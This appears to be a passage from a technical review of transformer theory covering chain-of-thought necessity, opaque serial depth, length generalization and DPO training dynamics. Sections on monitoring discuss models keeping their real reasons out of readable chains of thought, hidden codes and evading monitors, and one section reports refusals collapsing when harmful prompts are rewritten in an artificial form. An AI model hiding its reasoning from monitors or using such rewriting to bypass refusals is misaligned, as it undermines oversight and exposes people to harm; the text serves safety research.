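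Small transformers that wrote out each intermediate result scored 100% at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the intermediate results, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained without writing out intermediate results could track about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Depth does limit these models, but less than the number of layers suggests, since doubling the layers nearly quadrupled the length they could track.

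He and colleagues also gave the problem in words to the open-weight Qwen3 models. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on four rearrangements. Without a chain, no model scored above 3%. The paper presents this as the predicted drop to the limit set by depth, but depth cannot explain a failure on four rearrangements if a two-layer network can track eight. The Qwen3 models did just as badly on two other families of rearrangements that constant-depth circuits can handle. The models probably never learned to solve such problems in one pass.

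### Minimum lengths and meaningless tokens

Proofs that a particular problem needs a long chain are rare. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves one such result without relying on any conjecture. If each head attends to exactly one position, PARITY needs a chain whose length is at least proportional to the input's. The proof shows that fixing a small, well-chosen share of the input bits makes every internal value depend on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits then determines the whole chain and the answer, with most bits still free. But flipping any free bit must change the answer, so a chain that short cannot solve PARITY.

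The same method gives linear lower bounds for multiplication and for finding a median. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a network with $E$ one-way links and $V$ points, *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives a lower bound proportional to $E\log V$.

The PARITY bound depends on hard attention, because softmax transformers can in theory solve PARITY in one pass. Amiri and colleagues' trained transformers still behaved much as the bound predicts. On strings of up to 500 bits, they succeeded if they wrote down at least every third partial result and failed if they wrote down fewer.

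Padding the input with rows of dots helped much less on PARITY than these steps did, even when the dots were far longer than the input. Dots give the network more positions to compute on in parallel, but no intermediate result goes back to the first layer. He and colleagues conclude that padding can replace a chain only on tasks that parallel computation can solve, and they cite earlier studies in which padding reproduced some of the gains. On such tasks, a model can benefit from extra tokens that give a human reader no information about the computation.

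For ordinary tasks, we don't know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of thought of four open reasoning models with filler, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. This shows that these models rely on their chains, but not that every model would have to. Replacing the chain also deletes any answer it had already reached, which could account for much of the drop. When Qwen3-32B had to answer problems from a 2024 mathematics competition after only half its chain, it was right 33% of the time, and that first half already contained the answer for 38% of the problems.

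### Counting the depth of real architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points that people can interpret, such as one written token and the next. They take the smallest such length among all polynomial-size circuits that compute the same function. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding $k$ numbers takes about $\log_2 k$ steps. Finding the true minimum is intractable, so they calculate upper bounds. For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the bound at a context of $T$ tokens is $11{,}322+20\log_2 T$, or 11,662 at the maximum context. For the 1-billion-parameter version, it is 4,490.

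Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation. Under this rule, they bound the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model at 1,954, so figures are comparable only if they use the same rule. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ entries and a context of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

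$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17).$$

With 60 layers, 8,192 entries and a million tokens, this comes to 5,340. They found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and project that depth will double only every three to four years if current trends continue.

The measure counts operations, and no theorem converts 5,340 operations into the length of a plan that a model could make without writing. Some of these operations hardly matter for reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because each layer repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers, and Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a reason to think that planning needs depth: under widely held conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve Markov decision processes, a standard planning problem. But that is a worst-case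 result about large instances, and a decision to leave one fact out of an answer may need very little planning.

### Designs that pass on more than text

In a standard transformer, every written token ends one opaque stretch and starts another. Other designs let hidden vectors carry reasoning further.

| Design | What carries the reasoning | Opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | One forward pass |
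| Looped transformer | Vectors sent through the same layers again | One pass times the number of loops |
| Mamba and similar recurrent layers | A hidden state with a simple update rule | Moderately higher |
| Latent reasoning, as in Meta's COCONUT | Vectors fed back in place of tokens | One pass times the number of latent steps |
| Memory of stored activations | Vectors kept between conversations | No limit from the architecture alone |

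Recurrence does not always add much depth. In general, a network that updates a hidden state at every token has a depth that grows with the number of tokens. In Mamba, however, the update has the form $h_t=a_th_{t-1}+b_t$, and two updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

$$h_{t+1}=(a_{t+1}a_t)\,h_{t-1}+(a_{t+1}b_t+b_{t+1}).$$

A circuit can therefore merge the updates in pairs, as with the cups, so it needs only about $\log_2 T$ rounds for $T$ tokens. Sheffield and colleagues expect a moderate increase for related layers too, such as those in Kimi-K3. Hybrid models such as Olmo Hybrid, which mix attention with recurrent layers, may therefore keep the depth limit, depending on the exact update rule.

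Latent reasoning is a much larger change, because a model that takes 1,000 latent steps has 1,000 times the opaque depth of one forward pass. Any fixed number of latent steps still counts as constant depth in circuit theory, so He and colleagues' ceiling applies to this model too. The asymptotic theorem therefore sets the same limit on two designs whose capacity for hidden reasoning differs a thousandfold, which is why a numerical measure is useful despite its flaws.

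### Needed, readable and true

The theorems don't require a readable chain. In Li and colleagues' construction, the chain is a string of 0s and 1s. In the cup example, a model could replace the 120 arrangements with 120 unrelated English words, and the chain would work just as well.

Chains of thought may stay readable because pretraining on human text gives tokens their ordinary meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect those meanings to persist unless later training strongly favors other meanings. But reinforcement learning on difficult problems rewards chains for being useful, whether or not people can follow them. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain as interpretable because of how the model was initialized, even if its text later becomes garbled. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate depth before training, but a low depth score therefore doesn't guarantee readable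 text.

Researchers can look for hidden codes in a model's chain of thought by paraphrasing it, which should destroy information that depends on exact wording. Sheffield and colleagues describe mixed results from 2026. In one study, paraphrasing moderately reduced performance, partly because it removed expressions of doubt. In Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview, a base model learned about as much from paraphrased reasoning as from the original.

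Depth does not determine how easy a model is to monitor, either. Sheffield and colleagues report that the chains of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors, although OpenAI's chief scientist puts the model's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

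Readable text can also leave out a model's real reasons. On this point, He and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025, including Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which found that chains of thought often fail to state why a model gave its answer. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, models in 2025 studies struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required a chain of thought, though training could eventually change that. Those results concern reasoning that a model must write down to do the task. A model that audits a company's accounts may have to write out a long calculation, and every line may be correct. But if working out its reason for skipping one account takes only a single forward pass, that reason may never appear in the text.

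## If a behaviour can be represented, will training find it?

Most of the theorems so far concern expressivity. They prove that certain weights exist, but training may never find them. There is much less theory about learnability, so claims about it have to rely more on experiments.

### Seven theories, nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with trained models. For each of 19 tasks, they worked out whether each theory implies that the task is easy or hard for transformers, proving new results where the literature had no answer. The tasks include taking a majority vote over bits, looking up an entry in a list, matching brackets, adding binary numbers and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

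The theory with the best record is based on C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. Counting is enough to check whether brackets of one kind balance, because the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts must be equal at the end. A softmax transformer can run any C-RASP program, because a head that gives every earlier token equal weight computes the fraction of tokens that meet a condition.

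In the main experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch on one input size at a time, from 8 to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 examples. For most tasks, they rescaled accuracy so that the best constant guess scores 0% and perfect performance scores 100%. A task counted as easy if at least one of five training runs scored 90% or more on new inputs at the largest size. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a score of 90% means answering 95% of the questions correctly.

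They also gave 17 of the tasks, described in words with three solved examples, to five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Here a task counted as easy if at least one model reached 90% at size 128.

| Theory | What it models | Matches, small models | Matches, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Attention that only counts | 16 of 19 | 12 of 17 |
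| Star-free | Hard attention to earlier tokens | 15 of 19 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | Hard attention in both directions | 12 of 19 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | A limit on what earlier text can pass to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | Softmax attention, as threshold circuits | 10 of 19 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | Many computers exchanging messages in rounds | 10 of 19 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one bit changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 2 of 7 |
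| No theory: call every task hard | | 11 of 19 | 15 of 17 |

The last row, calculated from the outcomes, gives the score for predicting failure on every task. Only eight tasks were easy for the small models and only two for the pretrained ones. C-RASP does clearly better than always predicting failure on the small models, with 16 of 19 correct, but worse on the pretrained models, with 12 of 17.

Across the seven theories, 34 of 40 predictions that a small model would fail were correct, compared with 47 of 83 predictions that it would succeed. Besides the reliance on handcrafted constructions, some of the predictions of success are weak by design, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what a transformer can compute, and MPC and BAPO limit communication between positions but allow unlimited computation at each one.

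The six wrong predictions of failure involve just three tasks, and each prediction comes from a theory that leaves out something real attention can do. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO assume hard attention, which cannot average over the whole input, so they wrongly predict that majority voting is hard. C-RASP cannot look up a token by its content, so it wrongly predicts failure on two lookup tasks.

### Right for the wrong reason

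The star-free, AC0 and C-RASP bounds correctly predict that PARITY is hard, but they concern inputs of unbounded length, and the small models already failed at eight bits. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, few enough for a small lookup table. Even with 65,536 training examples drawn from them, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1% across the five runs, so the obstacle seems to be optimization.

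Small models also failed to decide whether a network contains a given link when the training data gave only the final answer. Models of nearly every size succeeded once Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list of links and labelled each link as a match or not. Moving the question probably helped too, since the model could then compare each link with it while reading. Either way, a transformer of the same size could represent a solution that the original training had not found.

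The pretrained models had to answer without reasoning, because the seven theories describe a single forward pass. They succeeded reliably only at checking whether all bits are 1 and whether a link is in a list. In a separate test, Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at medium effort, and it solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one form of list lookup. The researchers attribute the bracket failures largely to the answer format, which required every legal next symbol after every prefix. The low scores in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot can do when it can write out its reasoning.

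### Solutions that are hard to hit

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty of PARITY by the shape of the solutions rather than their absence. Their measure is average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function $f$ on strings of $n$ bits, it is the number of single bits whose flipping would change the answer, averaged over all strings:

$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{i: f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\},$$

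where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. With three bits, flipping any bit always changes the parity, so PARITY has sensitivity 3. For majority, no single flip changes the answer on 000 or 111, and two flips do on each of the other six strings, so the average is 1.5. The gap widens with length. At 101 bits PARITY has sensitivity 101 and majority about 8, because majority's sensitivity grows only with the square root of $n$.

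Hahn and Rofin then consider shifting all of a trained network's weights a tiny distance in a random direction. With answers coded as +1 and −1, they prove that, however small the shift, the average squared change in the output on long enough inputs is at least about $as_n(f)/n$ minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For PARITY this ratio is 1 at every length, so almost any shift ruins the solution. For majority the ratio falls towards zero as inputs get longer.

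Because attention dilutes each input bit, flipping one bit changes a head's output only slightly. Layer normalization can magnify that change into a different answer, but it also magnifies small errors in the weights. The weights that compute PARITY on long strings are therefore isolated, and nearby weights compute functions that are much less sensitive to individual bits. Chiang and Cholak built softmax transformers for PARITY by hand and found that training didn't reach their solution.

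The theorem proves that such solutions are brittle. It doesn't prove that optimizers miss them, though this is plausible and Hahn and Rofin support it with experiments. The theorem covers only functions of bits, with all strings equally likely, and it concerns the limit of long inputs, so it doesn't strictly explain the failure at eight bits. Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee success either. Altabaa and colleagues' small models failed on binary addition, which the theory does not class as hard. The brittleness disappears when the model may write intermediate steps, which fits the earlier finding that transformers can learn PARITY by writing down partial results.

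### From short inputs to long ones

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved when an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs. For a context window of $n$ tokens, the learner considers every transformer that matches the target function exactly on all inputs of up to $n/2$ tokens. It then picks one whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the lowest among them. The complexity score adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the sizes of the weights and a penalty for long-range attention that depends only on position.

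Suppose one fixed algorithm solves the task at every length and uses positional information only periodically or locally. Then, once $n$ passes some threshold, the learner's choice is correct on the whole window, including the half outside its training data. Every C-RASP program is an algorithm of this kind. The result holds because bounded complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and as $n$ grows, every wrong one eventually makes a mistake on an input short enough to be in the training data.

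No real training run resembles this learner. With an alphabet of two symbols there are about $2\times10^{15}$ strings of up to 50 tokens, and the learner fits all of them perfectly. It also finds a solution with a nearly minimal complexity score, while real optimizers follow gradients and don't minimize that score. Huang and colleagues say that standard initialization tends to keep the long-range penalty small anyway, so ordinary training may have a similar bias.

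The predictions are more accurate than the assumptions would suggest. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) rates the C-RASP framework as the most predictive account of length generalization so far. When Altabaa and colleagues trained on sizes up to 32 and tested up to 256, C-RASP matched 13 of 16 outcomes, while always predicting failure would have matched 10. But success depended heavily on the position encoding, and no single encoding worked for every task. C-RASP predicts success for brackets of one kind with unlimited nesting, but only one of the 27 combinations of model size and encoding succeeded, in one of its five runs.

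Huang and colleagues' theorem gives no figure for the threshold. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, supplied the first ones for transformers of one and two layers. For one layer at finite precision, two of the idealized transformers that nearly agree on all inputs of up to $N$ tokens nearly agree at every length, where $N$ is of the order of

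$$\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{L^2\Delta^7|\Sigma|^6\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, $L$ is a measure of the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the period of the position encoding, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens, $\tau$ is the reach of local position rules, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The proof replaces any long input with a short one that has nearly the same proportions of tokens. Both transformers behave almost the same on the short input as on the long one.

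The bounds are too large to be useful for a deployed model. With 16 bits and a gap of 0.5, the first term is about four billion tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the sixth power of the vocabulary size alone is $10^{30}$. Izzo and colleagues present the bounds as qualitative guides to what makes a task need longer training inputs, and their experiments show effects in the predicted direction. They also point out that average error cannot be bounded without some regularity in the data. For example, if certain tokens occur only in long inputs, training on short inputs cannot determine how the model will handle those tokens.

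Guarantees are weaker for deeper networks. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gave a bound for a restricted class of two-layer C-RASP programs, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proved that C-RASP in general has no computable bound. No algorithm can decide whether two C-RASP programs always give the same answer, but a computable bound would make this possible, because a computer could compare the programs on every string up to that length. For a fragment equivalent to fixed-precision transformers, the same paper proves an exponential bound and shows that the worst case requires such lengths. These results all concern idealized learners, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves bounds for gradient-based training as a major open task.

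### What pretraining changes

Limits found in small networks trained on one task might vanish in a model pretrained on trillions of tokens. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with copying and retrieval tasks. In the retrieval tasks, the model receives a string and a query symbol and has to return the symbol just to the left or right of the query symbol in the string. A version of C-RASP with operations on positions predicts that left and right are equally hard.

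Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at copying what came after a token than what came before it. The cause appears to be an imbalance in their attention heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which is useful throughout ordinary text. Mirror-image heads, which copy what came before, are weaker. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled the induction heads, forward copying collapsed and backward copying barely changed. Disabling the mirror-image heads had the opposite effect. The imbalance also appears in practical tasks. Llama 3 models could list software changes from a project's history in the given order almost perfectly, but did worse when they had to reverse the order.

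Fine-tuning largely removed this asymmetry, but the limits that theory predicts remained. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. Among runs that fitted the training data perfectly, accuracy on the longer inputs stayed perfect for every task with a C-RASP program and fell for every task without one.

Larger models showed signs of the same limit without fine-tuning. They copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, but made mistakes when copying scrambled pseudo-Latin paragraphs of about 500 tokens. The mistakes almost always began at tokens that had several different continuations in the text, where theory predicts difficulty. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the fine-tuning covered only one fairly small model with one type of position encoding.

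One of the tasks that GPT-2 failed to extend to longer inputs was returning the symbol after the query's last occurrence. Altabaa and colleagues' small models did extend a nearly identical lookup task. The distance to the last occurrence may explain the different results. Altabaa and colleagues used an alphabet of four symbols, so the last occurrence was on average only four tokens back, however long the string. Veitsman and colleagues placed every occurrence in the first half of the string, so the model had to look further back as the input grew. Their test also used a different position encoding and a stricter standard of success.

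### Theory at seven billion parameters

Expressivity theory has also guided the design of a full-sized model. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with recurrent layers and kept the training largely the same. They proved that such a hybrid can track a series of swaps between variables in a program and use the result to look up an entry in a long list. A pure transformer cannot do this at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ, and a purely recurrent network runs out of memory for the list. Small models trained on the task showed the same pattern.

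At full scale, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. It isn't obvious why being able to track swaps should help with either. Merrill and colleagues suggest that language modelling consists of very many separate skills, and that a more expressive architecture can learn some of them from fewer examples. The scaling curves they derive from this assumption have the right general shape.

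A more direct test suggests that greater expressivity may not be the cause of the hybrid's advantage in language modelling, though the advantage itself is well supported. Negative eigenvalues in the recurrent layers let their hidden state swap two values. Without them, the small hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version of the swap-and-lookup task fell from nearly perfect to 57%. If tracking swaps were behind the gains in language modelling, removing negative eigenvalues should hurt there too, but it made almost no difference. At one billion parameters, the error was 0.667 bits per byte without them and 0.669 with them.

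The advantage also didn't last through every later stage of training. After fine-tuning and preference training with a recipe developed mostly for Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 73.6% on MMLU against Olmo 3's 69.1%, but 10.1% on a 2024 mathematics competition where Olmo 3 scored 23.5%. Merrill and colleagues did not study whether changing the architecture affects safety behaviour.

### Refusing what looks harmful

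Suppose some setting of a model's weights would make it refuse every harmful request. Safety training uses a finite number of examples, most of them in ordinary language. The narrower rule "refuse requests that resemble these examples" fits them equally well, so which rule the model learns depends on the biases of pretraining and of the optimizer.

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, looked for signs of a narrower rule. They rewrote prompts in a fully reversible artificial form that keeps the meaning, and adapted each model until it could work with that form. Then they compared the models' results on three tests of knowledge and reasoning with their results on a test of harmful requests.

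| Model | Harmful responses, ordinary form | Harmful responses, rewritten form | Largest change on the three ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.3% | 74.3% | 9.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 43.0% | 7.3 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 67.7% | 15.0 points (a gain) |
| Gemma 7B | 18.7% | 69.7% | 13.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.7% | 67.0% | 70.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3% | 78.0% | 6.3 points |

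In most of these models, the change of form reduced ability much less than it reduced refusal. The effect was milder in Claude 4 Sonnet, where harmful responses rose from 0% to 12%. The exceptions were Qwen2.5, which lost nearly all its skill at arithmetic word problems, and Mistral, which complied with most harmful requests in either form, leaving little room for an increase.

Fine-tuning itself may account for part of the effect. In the main fine-tuning experiment, a tenth of the data consisted of harmful examples, which would weaken refusals on their own. GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful responses to 0% of ordinary prompts before fine-tuning and 13.3% afterwards. But Li and colleagues also found the gap after fine-tuning on only harmless examples, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet showed it without any change to their weights. The samples are small, with 100 prompts per test and three runs,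 but a rise from 2.3% to 43.0% is too large to be noise.

One possible reason is that pretraining presents facts and reasoning in many different forms, while safety training is shorter and more uniform, so refusal may stay tied to the forms in which the model learned it. The results fit this explanation but don't test it.

This is only analogous to a transformer failing outside its training lengths. In both cases, the examples leave the model's behaviour open beyond the range they cover. But a precise rule determines whether a string of brackets balances, and no such rule exists for harm, so nobody can write a C-RASP program for it or calculate its average sensitivity. Average sensitivity also weights all strings equally, and nearly all strings are gibberish. Huang and colleagues' learner receives the correct answer for every short input, whereas safety training provides scattered judgements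 that sometimes conflict. The small networks start from random weights, while safety training modifies a model that has already been trained on a great deal of text about harm. The formal results therefore don't show that a general habit of refusal is unlearnable, or estimate how many examples it would take to learn.

To get closer to an answer, developers could add refusals in one unfamiliar form to the safety training, then test the model in other forms left out of training. If refusal also improved in those forms, then training can find a broader rule, and the original examples were too uniform to teach it. If refusal improved only in the added form, the model would still be matching forms, and each new form would need its own examples.

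## Does preference training reach the policy its theory describes?

Unlike most stages of training, preference training has a theory that gives an exact formula for the model that perfect optimization would produce. Researchers in this field call a model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The reference policy is the model that preference training starts from.

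### The ideal result

For RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons, and this network gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The optimizer looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high average reward but stays close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

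$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

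where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Since an exponential is never zero, the optimum reweights the reference policy's outputs but never removes one. Suppose a harmful response has a reference probability of 0.01, and its reward is $10\beta$ below that of every other response. Its probability under the optimum is about 4.6 in ten million, so a billion responses to this prompt would still include roughly 460 harmful ones. Reducing the probability to one in a trillion would take a reward gap of about $23\beta$. The KL divergence for the $10\beta$ case is only about 0.01, because the other 99% of the probability barely moves. A small divergence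 therefore doesn't mean that safety training had little effect.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that this property, called support preservation, is not limited to the KL penalty. They studied a broad family of penalties and found that the usual shortcut for training on preferences works exactly when the optimum gives every response some probability. In exact arithmetic, a softmax output layer prevents zero probabilities whatever the training method. A deployed system can still block a response, for example by discarding unlikely tokens or filtering the output. The formula also does not establish whether a user can find a prompt that makes the remaining harmful responses likely.

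### From the formula to a training method

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a way to skip the separate reward model. Let $\rho(y)$ be the factor by which a policy multiplies the reference probability of response $y$. For the optimal policy, solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

DPO also uses the Bradley–Terry model of human choice. In this model, people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the reward of $y_w$ exceeds that of $y_l$. A reward gap of 1, for instance, means that 73% of choices go to the better response. In the difference between two rewards, the unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels out. The optimizer can therefore adjust the policy directly, by minimizing the average over the data of

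$$\log\!\left(1+e^{-\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]}\right).$$

Minimizing this loss leads to $\pi^*$ under four assumptions.

| Assumption | Usual situation in practice |
|---|---|
| The Bradley–Terry model, with one reward function, describes people's choices | Annotators disagree, and some comparisons are little better than noise |
| The data covers all relevant responses | Often two responses per prompt |
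| Some setting of the weights produces $\pi^*$ | Far fewer weights than possible pairs of prompt and response |
| Training reaches the minimum of the loss | A limited number of gradient steps |

### Training to refuse that reduced refusal

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often by training them with DPO. For each prompt, the model generated two responses. An automatic judge marked refusals as preferable, and a reward model broke ties. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The models already refused most of the training prompts, so for over 70% of them both responses were refusals, and training favoured one refusal over the other.

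The cause is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely even as the loss falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses. Suppose the preferred response falls from 40% to 10% and the rejected one from 30% to 0.1%. The ratio between them rises from 1.3 to 100, so the loss falls, but the combined probability of responses that appear nowhere in the data rises from 30% to about 90%.

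Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived when a single training step has this effect. Let $g_w$ be the direction in which changing the weights raises the log-probability of the preferred response fastest, and $g_l$ the same for the other response. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_w-g_l$. For a small step, the preferred response's log-probability therefore changes in proportion to

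$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l .$$

If the two responses depend on many of the same weights, the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ can exceed $\|g_w\|^2$, and training that lowers the rejected response's probability then lowers the preferred response's too. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. When Jian and colleagues tracked a small Qwen model, the preferred response's probability rose slowly at first, then fell once $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$ turned negative.

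The lost probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. A model scores each token by comparing its internal vector with a fixed vector for that token. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector along the difference between those two tokens' vectors. Much of what the tokens share, including their negative meaning, cancels out, and the remainder can point towards "Yes". In Razin and colleagues' tests on single prompts, the probability of "No" in the small model OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Two refusals also share most of their meaning, which may be why the safety training moved probability towards compliance. But the theory does not determine which full-length responses will gain probability.

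Jian and colleagues find that the probability often goes to the answer that was already most likely. They gave a small Qwen model the problem $11\times12$ and trained it on sampled right and wrong answers, leaving out its most likely answer. The right answers gained probability and the wrong ones lost it, but the omitted answer also gained, so training reinforces an error if that answer is wrong.

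The formula for $\pi^*$ seems to forbid displacement on this scale, because the KL penalty covers every response. But a dataset with two responses per prompt enforces much less than that. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also solves a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data. If some response outside the data has a reward $M$ at least as high as those inside, the solution to this second problem gives each response in the data the probability

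$$\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-M)/\beta-1}.$$

Every response in the data, including the preferred one, then falls to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability. The ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses is exactly the same as under $\pi^*$, so both solutions have the same loss. The problem is that the data covers too few responses, so having more annotators compare the same two would not fix it.

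### How well the remedies work

Better data is the remedy with the most direct evidence on refusals. Razin and colleagues developed a score for how similar two responses look to the model. Their derivation assumes the model's internal vectors can be adjusted freely, which is false of a real network, but the score correctly ranked subsets of training data by how much displacement they caused. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct responses raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but keeping more lowered them. A human-labelled dataset with more varied responses avoided displacement without filtering. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented refusal rates from falling, but raised them less than filtering did.

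Later methods mostly change the loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred response's term by a number slightly below 1, which weakens training's tendency to lower the probability of both responses. They prove a trade-off between raising the preferred response's probability and preserving the margin between the two responses. In calculations on test data, the change raises the preferred response's probability for 71.4% of pairs and shrinks the margin for 81.7%. Jian and colleagues add a penalty whenever $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. If $g_w is at least as long as $g_l$, the overlap cannot exceed $\|g_w\|^2$, so a small step cannot lower the preferred response's probability.

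A single response contributes least to the KL penalty when its probability is $1/e$ times its reference value, which is where the factor of 37% comes from. Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO method replaces this penalty with one that is lowest when the probability stays at its reference value. In training on summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and performed about as well as DPO.

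These three methods improve the training dynamics, but their tests cover conversation, reasoning and summaries, so the results don't show how much refusal each method would preserve. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does target safety. It adjusts how hard training pushes on each response in a pair according to how well the model has understood it, and reports safer models with competitive general ability. No remedy has become standard enough to end the problem. In September 2026, *Suan* still described displacement as a structural feature of all DPO-like losses, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposed using near-identical pairs only as rough evidence about the right direction.

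### Perfect data and the wrong policy class

DPO can fail even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Its derivation assumes that the policy can set each response's probability separately, but in a real network, changing a weight to affect one response also affects others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely.

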